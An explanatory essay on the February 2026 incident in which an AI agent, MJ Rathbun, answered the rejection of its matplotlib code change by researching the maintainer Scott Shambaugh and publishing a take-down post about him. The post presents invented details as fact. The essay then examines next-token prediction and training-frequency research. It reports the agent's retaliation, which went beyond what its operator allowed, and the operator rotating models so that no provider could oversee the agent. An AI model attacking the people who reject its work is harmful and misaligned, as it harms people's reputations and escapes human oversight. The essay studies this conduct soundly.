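# Pattern completion or deliberate choice: explaining why a language model writes what it writes

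## The blog post and the two explanations given for it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, as do AI agents, which edit code, send messages and publish web pages, sometimes with nobody watching. When a model writes something that looks motivated, such as an insult or an apology, people tend to explain it in one of two ways. Some say the model completed a pattern by writing the sort of text that usually follows the text before it. Others say the system had a reason for writing it and was trying to get something.

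In February 2026, a small software dispute led to public disagreement over these two explanations. An AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library, rejected the change. The agent published a blog post attacking him by name, and soon afterwards published an apology. The incident is unusually well documented, but nobody has established which language model wrote the post.

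### How a model comes to write anything

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A rare surname such as Shambaugh usually takes several. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process is called next-token prediction, and it repeats well over a thousand times to produce a blog post of 1,100 words.

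The text so far is usually called the context. For a chatbot, it includes the developer's instructions and the conversation. For an agent, it can also include files, web pages, error messages and whatever the model has already written. Everything else the model brings to the task is in its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. So any explanation of why a model wrote a sentence has to involve the context, the weights or the random sampling of words.

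In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the web, including forum quarrels and angry blog posts. In post-training, which covers all later training, developers adjust the model using example answers, human preferences between answers, or success at tasks such as fixing bugs. A model that has only been pretrained may continue a question with three more questions, while a post-trained model will normally answer it.

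An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to search a website or save a file. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the context, and the model writes the next action. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on a personal computer, released about two weeks before the incident. Each OpenClaw agent has a plain-text file named SOUL.md, the "soul document", that describes who the agent is and how it should behave.

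### The rejected code and the attack

The proposed change was tiny. Shambaugh had noticed that matplotlib could replace one function for joining columns of numbers with a faster one. He wrote this up as a "good first issue", a task that maintainers leave open so that new programmers can learn how the project works. He later said that the write-up and the speed tests had taken him longer than making the change himself would have.

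On February 10 the agent took the task. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's own blog, describes how a script replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files and the project's automatic checks failed almost immediately. The agent then limited the change to three places where it was safe and submitted it, claiming a 36% speedup, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The post's tone matters for what came later. The agent calls its first replacement "blind" and uses the headings "What I Did", "Initial Approach" and "What Went Wrong".

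Shambaugh closed the request. As Shambaugh tells it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts under that title, this was routine. Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month and a flood of machine-written contributions, and its maintainers require a human who can show that they understand any new code. The issue was also one that they had set aside for beginners. (In further discussion the maintainers concluded that the speedup was fragile and depended on the machine, so they would not have merged the code from anybody.)

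The agent described what it did next in a report, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It looked up Shambaugh's account on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code, and searched his past contributions. It found seven or more accepted performance changes, one of them with a speedup of 25%. It then wrote what it called a "scathing blog post", published it on its website and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. The report has a section headed "Counterattack", and its list of commands includes the lookup of Shambaugh's account under the label "Research the target".

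The agent's post, *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*, is a take-down post, a blog post written to criticise and discredit a named person, in a style familiar to anyone who reads blogs. It opens with short denials (the code had not been wrong, had not broken anything, had not been bad), followed by "Let that sink in." The agent then claims that Shambaugh felt threatened after seeing an AI do his kind of work, and so "lashed out" to protect "his little fiefdom". It calls this "insecurity, plain and simple". Shambaugh says the post also presents invented details as fact and uses personal information from elsewhere on the web to argue that he was "better than this".

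Shambaugh and a reader, Robert Lehmann, reconstructed the timing from GitHub's activity data. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The take-down, about 1,100 words long, appeared 8 hours into that period.

The agent apologized within the same stretch, both in the discussion thread and in a separate post, *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. The post's address carries the date February 11, the same as the attack. Longterm Wiki's copy begins "I crossed a line". The blogger DeepakNess quotes another passage, in which the agent wrote that it was "de-escalating" and would do better about reading project policies. The agent did not take the attack down, and it kept submitting code to other projects.

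### What the operator disclosed

For six days nobody claimed the agent. Then its operator wrote anonymously to Shambaugh, who published the statement in the last of his four posts, *The Operator Came Forward*. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software by itself. The agent's job was to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator had told it to schedule its own reminders to check mentions and answer issues, and to create a website and blog frequently about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages.

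The operator gave the agent little supervision. They say that most of their messages ran to five or ten words, and that when the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". They also say that they did not order the attack or read it before the agent posted it. When the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator replied only "you should act more professional". The statement as printed includes the clause "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which would contradict this account, but the clauses on either side are both denials, so a "not" has probably dropped out.

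The operator also switched between several models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. Without knowing which model wrote the post, nobody can check its training data, run it again on the same context or look inside it while it writes. Research findings about the causes of such text come from other models and apply to this one by inference.

The statement came with the soul document. The document differs in informative ways from OpenClaw's default file, a few lines of which Shambaugh had quoted earlier.

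| OpenClaw's default | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|
| "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." | "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| "have opinions" | "Have strong opinions." |
| "be resourceful before asking" | "Be resourceful." (asking comes last, "if you're stuck") |
| "be genuinely helpful" | no such line |

Several other lines in the agent's file encourage confrontation. The section "Don't stand down" includes "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you", followed by advice to push back when necessary. Other headings are "Call things out" and "Champion Free Speech", the latter with an instruction to always support the "USA 1st ammendment". Shambaugh finds it easy to see how these instructions could lead to a 1,100-word rant.

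But the same file contains "Charm over cruelty" and "Brevity is mandatory", and its "Only Real Rule" starts with "Don't be an asshole". The take-down post broke at least two of those three. The file is also mild compared with what people write to make models misbehave, and it uses none of their elaborate tricks for getting round safety training. Theahura, a blogger whom Shambaugh quotes, called it "a very tame configuration". "It followed its instructions" is therefore too simple an explanation, and experiments are needed to find out how much a file like this affects a model's output.

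The file ends with the line "This file is yours to evolve." An agent can edit its own soul document, and the operator does not know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added or changed. The agent itself remarked, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

### Did a person write it, or order it?

We need to ask whether a model wrote the post before asking why. Shambaugh sets out three possibilities and estimates the odds of each.

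He gives a 75% probability to autonomous operation, meaning that the agent wrote and published the post without anyone instructing, reviewing or approving it. He notes that the agent already had a blog and a record of activity on GitHub. The research and the back-to-back posts of about a thousand words came too fast for a person working by hand, and they contained obvious fabrications. The posts are full of habits typical of machine-written prose, while the operator's statement rambles and has spelling mistakes. The statement also uses curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts use straight ones. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not look like the work of a troll. The attack stayed online after the apology, as it might if no operator was paying attention.

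Within this 75%, Shambaugh distinguishes two ways the soul document could have come about. The operator may have written it more or less as it stands, in which case the attack was a predictable result of carelessness. The misspelt lines, such as the one about the programming God, support this because they sound human. Or the agent may have gradually edited the file into something combative. Many of the other lines read like machine prose, and the agent had spent time early on absorbing whatever it found on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

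Shambaugh puts the probability that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it, at 20%. The operator is anonymous, nobody can verify the statement, and its apology was half-hearted. The only public logs are of the activity on GitHub. The operator could have sent a message at any point in the 59 hours, and attention, ideology or mischief would each be a sufficient motive. Somebody also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story took off, though Shambaugh suspects this was the work of opportunists with no connection to the agent.

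The last 5% covers the possibility that a human pretended to be an AI and either wrote the post by hand or prompted for it in an ordinary chat. No attack of this type had happened before. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

These odds are the considered guess of one well-informed person, who was also the target. Activity at all hours, fast research and machine prose are strong evidence against a human posing as the agent, but very weak evidence against an operator who typed one sentence in the seventh hour, because the record would look the same. The evidence against that second possibility is mainly the operator's word, an argument from motive and some comments by the agent. In one of those comments, the agent wrote that it received guidance about not wasting tokens on arguments only after the matplotlib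 incident. However, the agent also seems to name itself as its own operator in that comment, and Shambaugh advises against giving the comment much weight.

He gives the change of tone too little weight. A reader commenting as Évelyne under Shambaugh's post doubted that the agent had acted alone, because the attack was too great a shift from the rest of its blog. The shift is plain when the "blind" replacement of February 10 is compared with the "little fiefdom" of February 11. It doesn't show that a person stepped in, because by the second day the agent's context also contained a rejection. But an account of the post should explain why the same agent wrote so differently a day apart.

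### The two explanations

The argument over what had happened inside the agent was liveliest on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One commenter pointed out that the agent could have drawn on the whole literature of conflict resolution but instead "reached for the lowest" tool available. The commenter thought it had "pattern-matched to the genre" of the aggrieved takedown and used what "works" to get attention.

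Further down the thread, another commenter objected to that second idea. This person wrote that the AI produced a take-down because that style "is the most common when looking at blog posts criticizing someone", and did not "choose" it because take-downs work. The commenter called talk of choice and reasoning a "fundamental error" that would keep the whole discussion from being fruitful.

This is the pattern-completion account in its simplest form, in which an output is the statistically likely continuation of its context, given the training. It is a claim about frequency and could be wrong, since perhaps most blog posts that criticise someone are not take-downs. A third commenter accepted the statistical picture but suggested that the style may have been over-represented in the training text and that the model may also have been rewarded in training for matching it. This adds post-training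 to pretraining, and it makes the account harder to refute, because hardly anyone outside the developers knows what a given model was rewarded for.

The other explanation came from people who were not proposing a theory. The operator said that they did not know why the agent had "decided based on your PR comment to post some kind of takedown blog post" (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change on GitHub). Shambaugh wrote that if the agent had acted by itself, software facing an obstacle had "independently chose[n] to attack the human standing in its way". He had earlier sketched how this might happen. The agent would take the rejection as an attack on its identity and on its core goal of being helpful, and an indignant post would be a resourceful and opinionated way to respond. This is a choice account because it explains the output by the agent's reasons, as a way to reach a goal.

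It is hard to tell how much the operator meant by "decided", since people also say that a printer has decided to jam. Shambaugh grants that agents like this one are computers playing characters, but calls the point "true but irrelevant" because a burglary is a burglary even if the burglar is only trying out the lifestyle. That is a fair response from the victim, and it shows who suffers the harm, but it doesn't explain what produced it.

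The agent's own report doesn't settle the matter, because the same process produced both the report and the attack. Taken at face value, the report describes a plan with a purpose, including a target, a counterattack and the lesson to "Fight back". But somebody who thinks the attack was a completed pattern will explain the report the same way, as text in the style of a campaign diary.

Some commenters tried to settle the question by asking which view predicts better. They doubted that anyone who believed the agent merely outputs probable text would have foreseen the attack. One of them argued that the attack is what you would expect if you model the agent as a person, because people get jealous and upset. This is a reasonable argument for describing the agent in human terms as a shortcut, but it is weak evidence that the agent made a choice. The model learned from text that jealous and upset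 people wrote, so a good predictor of such text would also produce an attack here. Both accounts fit the incident after the fact, so telling them apart takes other kinds of evidence.

### Four questions about one post

At least four things about the incident need explaining, and each may have a different explanation, but much of the debate treats it as a single event with a single cause.

1. Why this style? The clipped denials, the confident diagnosis of a stranger's psychology and the closing "I know where I stand" belong to a recognisable kind of writing. The Hacker News commenter's remark about what is most common speaks directly to this question, and to none of the other three.

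2. Why an attack? The agent could have asked about the policy, picked another issue or written a second dull post about lessons learned. A model can know the take-down style perfectly well and never use it. If the operator gave an order, much of the answer is that order. If not, the candidates include the soul document, the rejection itself and whatever training had made likely in such a situation.

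3. Why was it published? Plenty of people have written a furious draft and deleted it. Here there was a working blog, a standing instruction to post on it often, and an operator who had asked not to be consulted about replies. These facts would have carried a polite post to the web just as easily.

4. Why did an apology follow? Remorse is one reading, and the likely next text after a wave of criticism is another. There is also a duller one. The operator told the agent to act more professionally at some point after the criticism began, and the public record does not show whether that message arrived before the apology or after it.

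## How next-token prediction turns a context into a blog post

When the agent began its post about Shambaugh, its context probably contained the soul document, the instruction to blog often, a list of Shambaugh's past changes, and his explanation that he closed the request because the issue was "intended for human contributors". The agent then generated the post one token at a time. The arithmetic behind each token is simple enough to do by hand, and it shows what a phrase like "the most common style" can and can't mean.

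### From scores to a word

The software first cuts the context into tokens. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example of "This is preposterous!", which might become six tokens: "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and the exclamation mark. A model's vocabulary, the full list of tokens it can use, generally has 30,000 to 250,000 entries.

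Each token in the context becomes a list of numbers. A stack of layers, usually between 10 and 100 of them, mixes these lists, so that the numbers for each token come to reflect the text before it. From the result the network computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. Scores can be any size, positive or negative, and a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

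P(token i) = exp(sᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, Σ sums the same expression over every token in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, a token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

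The take-down post opens with "I just had my first pull request to matplotlib closed", according to the passage in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The next word is "Not", which starts the run of denials. Suppose that only three tokens could have come next: "Here" (as in "Here is what I learned"), "Not" and "Thanks". With invented scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives these probabilities, rounded to whole percentages:

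| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Here" | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| "Not" | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| "Thanks" | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

The software now draws one token at random with these probabilities. A low temperature makes the likeliest token even more likely to be drawn, and a high one gives less likely tokens a better chance. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. Two other common methods shorten the list before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the likeliest tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the likeliest tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 90%.

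In the toy example at a temperature of 1, "Not" comes up in about one draw out of four, even though "Here" is more likely. So one hostile post doesn't prove that hostility was the model's most likely output in that situation. Nobody can repeat the draw many times and count the attacks while the model is unknown.

The loop then repeats with the longer text and never changes an earlier token. An agent can edit a saved file, but it does so by writing more tokens.

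### How likely was the whole post?

Each step gives the probability of one token. The probability of a whole text is the product of all the steps:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here c is the context, x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the text, and the bar means "given". The product is high only if every token is reasonably likely after the ones before it, and a single bizarre word can make the whole text thousands of times less likely. As Chang and Bergen note, a model can use this formula to compute the probability of any text, including one it didn't write. A researcher with access to the right model could compare the probability of the actual take-down with that of a polite alternative.

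For long texts, the product of the token probabilities is extremely small. Suppose the post had 1,400 tokens and the model had given each of them a 50% chance. The probability of that exact post would be about one in 10⁴²¹, and a polite post of the same length would be just as improbable. Since no individual post is likely, the pattern-completion account has to be a claim about kinds of text, which compares the total probability of all the take-downs the model might have written with the total for all the polite posts.

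The probabilities themselves come from training. In pretraining, a formula called the cross-entropy loss scores the model's predictions at every position in the training text:

Loss = −(1/N) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)]

N is the number of tokens. With logarithms to base 2, the loss on a token is 1 bit if the model gave it a 50% chance, 2 bits if it gave it 25%, and about 6.6 bits if it gave it 1%. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The sum in brackets is the logarithm of the product in the previous formula, so lowering the loss is the same as making the training text more probable.

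This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text, and overconfidence raises it. Suppose that after a certain context the training text continues with "Not" three times out of four. A model that gives "Not" a 75% chance loses 0.81 bits on average. If it gave "Not" 99% and everything else 1%, it would lose 1.67 bits on average, because its loss would be so high in the remaining quarter of cases. The formula doesn't measure whether a text is kind, true or useful to the person who publishes it. The best support for the pattern-completion account is that pretraining pushes a model towards the frequencies in its training text.

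However, as Kelsey Piper points out in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), models fresh from this stage are nothing like today's chatbots. Post-training changes the scores, and the model behind MJ Rathbun had almost certainly gone through it. Softmax, sampling and the product rule still apply afterward, but the model's probabilities are no longer just estimates of how often something occurs on the web.

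### Why the model can't look up the answer

A table could also produce next-token probabilities, though it would be much cruder than a language model. It would list every context in the training text and count how often each token came next. This would work well enough for very short contexts. After "Let that sink", for example, "in" would presumably get most of the probability.

The table is useless for longer contexts. Even a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10⁸⁹ different strings of twenty tokens. The largest training corpora in Chang and Bergen's survey contained about 1.5 trillion tokens, and so at most about that many different twenty-token strings. Corpora have grown since, but they still contain only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

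Most of those 10⁸⁹ strings are gibberish, so this count overstates the problem. A fairer measure is how much of a sensible new text already occurs in the training text. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) built a tool to search the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens. They cut Reddit posts and scientific papers that people had written after the Pile's cutoff date into strings of ten tokens, and found only 2% of these strings in the Pile. A longer string is new whenever any part of it is new, so at twenty tokens the table would lack at least 98% of the entries it needed.

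Merrill and colleagues also calculated a theoretical limit, under which almost every string of 23 or more tokens should be new. The calculation assumes that at least 90% of the tokens in a string carry at least 1.8 bits of uncertainty each, an assumption they call "possibly strong".

Models also generate strings that were not in their training data. Merrill and colleagues ran the same test on text from Pythia-12B, which was trained on the Pile, and found that 93% of its ten-token strings were new. McCoy, Smolensky, Linzen and colleagues had already found in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) that strings of more than six words were almost always new in the output of smaller models trained on much less text.

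Language models do copy some text. Pythia-12B reproduced 64 tokens from the start of a standard software licence, a passage that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. Copying also increases at lower temperatures. At a temperature of 0.5, only 71% of the model's ten-token strings were new. These studies count only exact matches, so a stock sentence with a different name in it counts as new. A post can therefore contain almost no exact copying and still be stale throughout. The results rule out the idea that the model works as a lookup table, but they don't show that its writing is original in any broader sense.

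The agent's context was new as a whole. Nobody had previously put a file about a "scientific programming God" next to a failed attempt to speed up matplotlib and a list of Scott Shambaugh's accepted changes. To assign sensible probabilities to the next token, the model had to generalise from texts that resembled this context in some respect. Rejected applicants, indignant programmers and cheerful beginners have all written many such texts, and these suggest different continuations.

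### Weighing kinds of document

One way to describe this generalisation is to sort documents into kinds, such as take-downs, bug reports and posts about lessons learned, and to let the context determine how much each kind counts:

P(next token | context) = Σₖ P(kind k | context) × P(next token | kind k, context)

For each kind of document, this formula multiplies the probability that the current text is of that kind by the probability of the next token if it is. The Σ adds up these products.

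*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of this formula to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples. In the paper's example, GPT-3 is given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", and its top choice is "Polish". "A physicist" could also finish the sentence, but the first two lines are evidence that this text lists nationalities, so continuations of that kind get most of the weight.

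A list like this is unusual on the web, where a biography normally moves on from nationality to occupation. Xie and colleagues prove that a model can still predict the right answer as the examples accumulate, provided each example adds more information about the task than the odd format takes away. This result is useful for thinking about agents, because an agent's context is even odder, mixing a character description with error messages and search results.

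The proof doesn't carry over directly to a commercial model, because it assumes that the model has matched its training text exactly and that a fairly simple statistical process generated that text. The accompanying experiments used a small artificial dataset, and none involved hostile writing. The formula is best treated as an idealised description of the probabilities a good predictor would assign. It isn't evidence that a network contains a list of document kinds or adds anything up.

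Here is how the formula works for the take-down, with numbers invented for the purpose. Suppose that 2% of all blog posts are take-downs. Suppose also that three cues (a rejection, a named person and a grievance) occur together in the situations behind 30% of take-downs, but behind only 0.2% of other posts. The probability of a take-down, given the cues, is then:

P(take-down | cues) = (0.02 × 0.30) ÷ (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.002) = 0.0060 ÷ 0.00796 ≈ 75%

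The same calculation is easier to picture with counts of posts. Out of 100,000 posts, 2,000 are take-downs, and 600 of those have the cues. Of the other 98,000 posts, only 196 have the cues. So 600 of the 796 posts with the cues are take-downs.

In this example, take-downs make up 2% of all blog posts but 75% of the posts that fit the situation. The 75% is a conditional frequency. A predictor that has learned its training text well reproduces conditional frequencies, so the model would write a take-down three times out of four. "The most common style" can therefore explain something about the agent's post only if it means the most common style in a context like the agent's.

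The Hacker News commenter who blamed the most common style was referring to "blog posts criticizing someone", which already assumes the criticism. To explain why the agent attacked anyone, we need to know how often attacks follow the kind of context the agent had before it began the post, and nobody has measured that.

The 75% also depends heavily on the 0.2% guess. Plenty of people write calmly about having their work turned down, and some name the person who did it. If the three cues applied to 1% of other posts, the probability of a take-down would fall to 38%. At 2% it would be 23%, and the model would usually write something else. The example shows how a rare style can become the likely one, but not that this happened here.

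Still, conditional frequency could explain the sudden change of tone between the agent's first two posts. On February 10 Rathbun had nobody to blame, and the post ends with plans to wait for the maintainers' review and perhaps add some tests. Once the rejection was in the context, a predictor would be more likely to produce a different kind of document, even with the same weights and soul document. But the operator was also switching between models, so a different model may have written the second post.

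### How one hostile sentence leads to another

The weighing continues after the post begins. Each sampled token joins the text and counts as evidence about what kind of text this is, just as it would if someone else had written it.

In the invented example, a 75% probability of a take-down means odds of 3 to 1. If hostile sentences are five times as common in take-downs as in other posts with the same cues, and conciliatory sentences are five times as common in the other posts, then each new hostile sentence multiplies the odds by five and each new conciliatory one divides them by five.

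| Text written so far | Odds of a take-down | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One hostile sentence | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| Two hostile sentences | 75 to 1 | 99% |
| One conciliatory sentence | 3 to 5 | 38% |
| Two conciliatory sentences | 3 to 25 | 11% |

Two runs of the same model on the same context can produce completely different posts because of a random draw in the first sentence. After two sentences, each post's tone is fairly settled, and a reader who saw only one might well conclude that the model was set on that tone from the start.

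The table exaggerates how quickly this happens because it treats each sentence as independent evidence. In real writing, one hostile sentence tends to come with others, so the second adds less evidence than the first. The direction of the change is right, though. In Xie and colleagues' proof, the same kind of multiplication makes the weight of every wrong interpretation shrink exponentially as the number of examples grows.

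The agent's later report on its "two hours of war" fits this picture. It uses the same template as the harmless post of the day before, with sections called "What I Learned" and "Next Steps", and it lists routine obstacles such as a command that wouldn't run without its full path and a link in the wrong format. But the next steps are now to see whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down" and to document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". Next-token prediction could easily produce this by mixing two kinds of document, with the layout coming from work logs and the tone from campaign diaries.

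However, it is weak evidence for the mechanism. The rejection was probably still in the context when the agent wrote the report, so the cues that favoured the first hostile text could also have favoured the second.

The apology is harder to explain as a simple snowball effect, since two hostile posts should have made a third more likely. By the formula, something new in the context, such as the criticism or the operator's message, had to outweigh them. Such a reversal is possible under the formula, but we can't tell from it how much new text would be needed.

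### What the loss does not determine

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability the model gave to each actual next token, so two networks that assign the same probabilities get the same loss, even if they compute those probabilities differently. One might estimate what kind of document the context comes from and continue it the way such documents usually go. Another might represent an offended author, work out what that author wants, and predict what the author would write to get it. People wrote much of the training text with goals in mind, so tracking goals could be a good way to predict it.

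"It only predicts the next token" is a weaker objection to the choice account than it sounds. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training with evolution. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but somebody doing a maths problem is thinking about maths. Training on prediction likewise shaped the network without dictating the steps it takes. The essay gives an example from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its researchers found that Claude uses spiral shapes in a six-dimensional space to keep track of where a line of text should end, which would be hard to guess from the training loss.

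The comparison with evolution is a reason not to infer a simple internal procedure from the training objective. But it doesn't show that the network had a goal when it wrote about Shambaugh. Evolution produced people, who plan, but also bacteria, which reproduce very successfully without planning.

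## How far training-data frequency accounts for what models write

Researchers can directly measure how closely a finished model follows the frequencies in its training text only if they have both the model and the text. Most commercial developers keep their training data closed, so the evidence comes mainly from small or fully open models, and from experiments that give commercial models common and rare versions of the same task.

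### Predicting a model with simple counts

An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram rule predicts the next token from a table of counts for short runs. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) tested how often the predictions of such rules match those of a real model. Each rule uses at most the previous seven tokens, and each of those tokens can be matched exactly, ignored, or replaced by any other token. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule uses counts of what followed that exact phrase, and another uses counts of what followed "the", any one word, and then "dog".

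Nguyen trained a small model on 480 million tokens of children's stories that GPT-4 had written. For every prediction the model made on new stories, Nguyen searched for the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The best rule's top choice matched the model's 79% of the time. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

These numbers are weaker support for the pattern-completion account than they seem, because Nguyen picked each rule from 378 candidates after seeing the model's prediction. A fixed rule that always uses the longest run of up to seven tokens found in the training text matches the model's top choice only 57% of the time on the stories and 44% on Wikipedia. Nguyen calls the higher figures a description and not an explanation, since the method gives no way to know in advance which rule will fit.

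The match isn't just luck, though. Nguyen trained five copies of the model on the same stories in different orders. Where the copies agreed, some short rule usually fitted their predictions well, even if the context was rare in the training text. During training, the models' predictions also shifted consistently away from rules that use one or two tokens and towards rules that use more.

Some evidence also suggests that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, work poorly as frequency tables. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that they did worse than plain counting at learning n-gram rules with arbitrary probabilities.

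A rule that uses only seven tokens of context couldn't explain why the agent wrote a take-down at all, because the rejection was probably hundreds of tokens further back. Nguyen acknowledges this limit, noting that answering a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem takes more than associations between individual tokens. Nguyen speculates that similar rules may hold for categories of text.

### When the correct answer is unlikely text

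Another approach is to set a task where frequency shouldn't matter. If the task has one right answer, a system that simply follows the instructions will do equally well whether that answer is a common sentence or a strange one. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do better when the answer is a common sentence, because they were trained to predict web text.

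One test of GPT-4 used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common on the web as a shift of 12, although the two are equally hard to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but decoded the same message with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

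The differences in GPT-4's accuracy were large:

| Task | What varied | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding a message in a shift cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |

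The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), reports robust effects of probability across 11 tasks and five models, including versions of Claude, Llama and Gemini. McCoy and colleagues claim that low-probability cases are harder for models than high-probability ones under the same conditions, not that models can't do these tasks. They used plain requests and expected more elaborate prompts to raise accuracy.

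I find the apocalypse sentence more informative than the percentages. It does not appear in the message, yet it is fluent English of about the right length.

The take-down post may contain errors of the same kind. Shambaugh says it presents invented details as fact, and a tendency to write what is likely in the genre, whether or not it is true, would produce such details. This explanation is an inference from results on ciphers, and cipher experiments cannot confirm it for blog posts.

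### Reasoning models and newer evidence

The effect persisted in o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Unlike GPT-4, such models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and their developers train them to succeed at reasoning tasks, which might have removed the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview. Its accuracy at decoding the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

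Whether a task was common or rare had a much weaker effect. On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on both kinds. A gap reappeared when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, for instance by asking the model to sort lists of words that all began with "i" into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. On acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% on the common variant and 99.9% on the rare one, but it used far more tokens on the rare one.

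No comparable retest of a leading model from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes an informal trial of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The model decoded a cipher correctly but repeatedly expressed doubt about its answer because the decoded text made no sense in English. It failed at the reverse task of encoding a message.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 random strings of letters, for which no shift is the right answer. They measured the probability each model gave to each of the 26 possible shifts. Every model favoured some shifts over others, but the pattern differed from model to model, even though the models presumably learned from much of the same web text. It would therefore be risky to infer web frequencies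 from one model's preferences.

Other recent work finds that the effect of frequency depends on what you measure. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one as the words get rarer. Across seven base models, average accuracy on one type of passive sentence fell from 80% to 66%, while on causative sentences it hardly changed. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) looks at the senses of "may" and "must". Models trained on general text clearly followed the frequency of the senses on one dataset but did not do so consistently on another.

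So frequency still affects recent open models, but the size of the effect varies by construction. These experiments concern single words and sentences, whereas a take-down post is recognisable mainly by how its sentences work together.

### Sentence patterns from the training text

*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024), by Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, is the study closest to the question of style. They replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for recurring sequences, which they call templates. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share a template, although the only word they have in common is "a".

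Shaib and colleagues mainly studied OLMo-7B Instruct, a post-trained model whose training data is public. They randomly sampled 10 billion tokens from the pretraining text and listed the sample's 50,000 most common sequences of six parts of speech. The list included about 75% of the model's templates and about 34% of a comparison set. The body of the paper describes this set as random sequences that weren't templates, but the abstract describes it as human-authored text, so the comparison needs some caution.

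The 75% figure is also less surprising than it looks, because a sequence that recurs often in one large body of English will probably recur in another. The sequences a competent human writer uses most might well be on the list too.

In summaries of film reviews, 95% of the models' texts contained at least one six-word template, compared with 38% of the human texts. If a model only reproduced the frequencies in human writing, it should use templates about as often as people do. Changing the temperature or the sampling method made almost no difference for OLMo. Part of the gap may come from comparing one model's output with the work of many people, since any single writer repeats themselves. But the result suggests that models can exaggerate common patterns, and later training is one possible reason.

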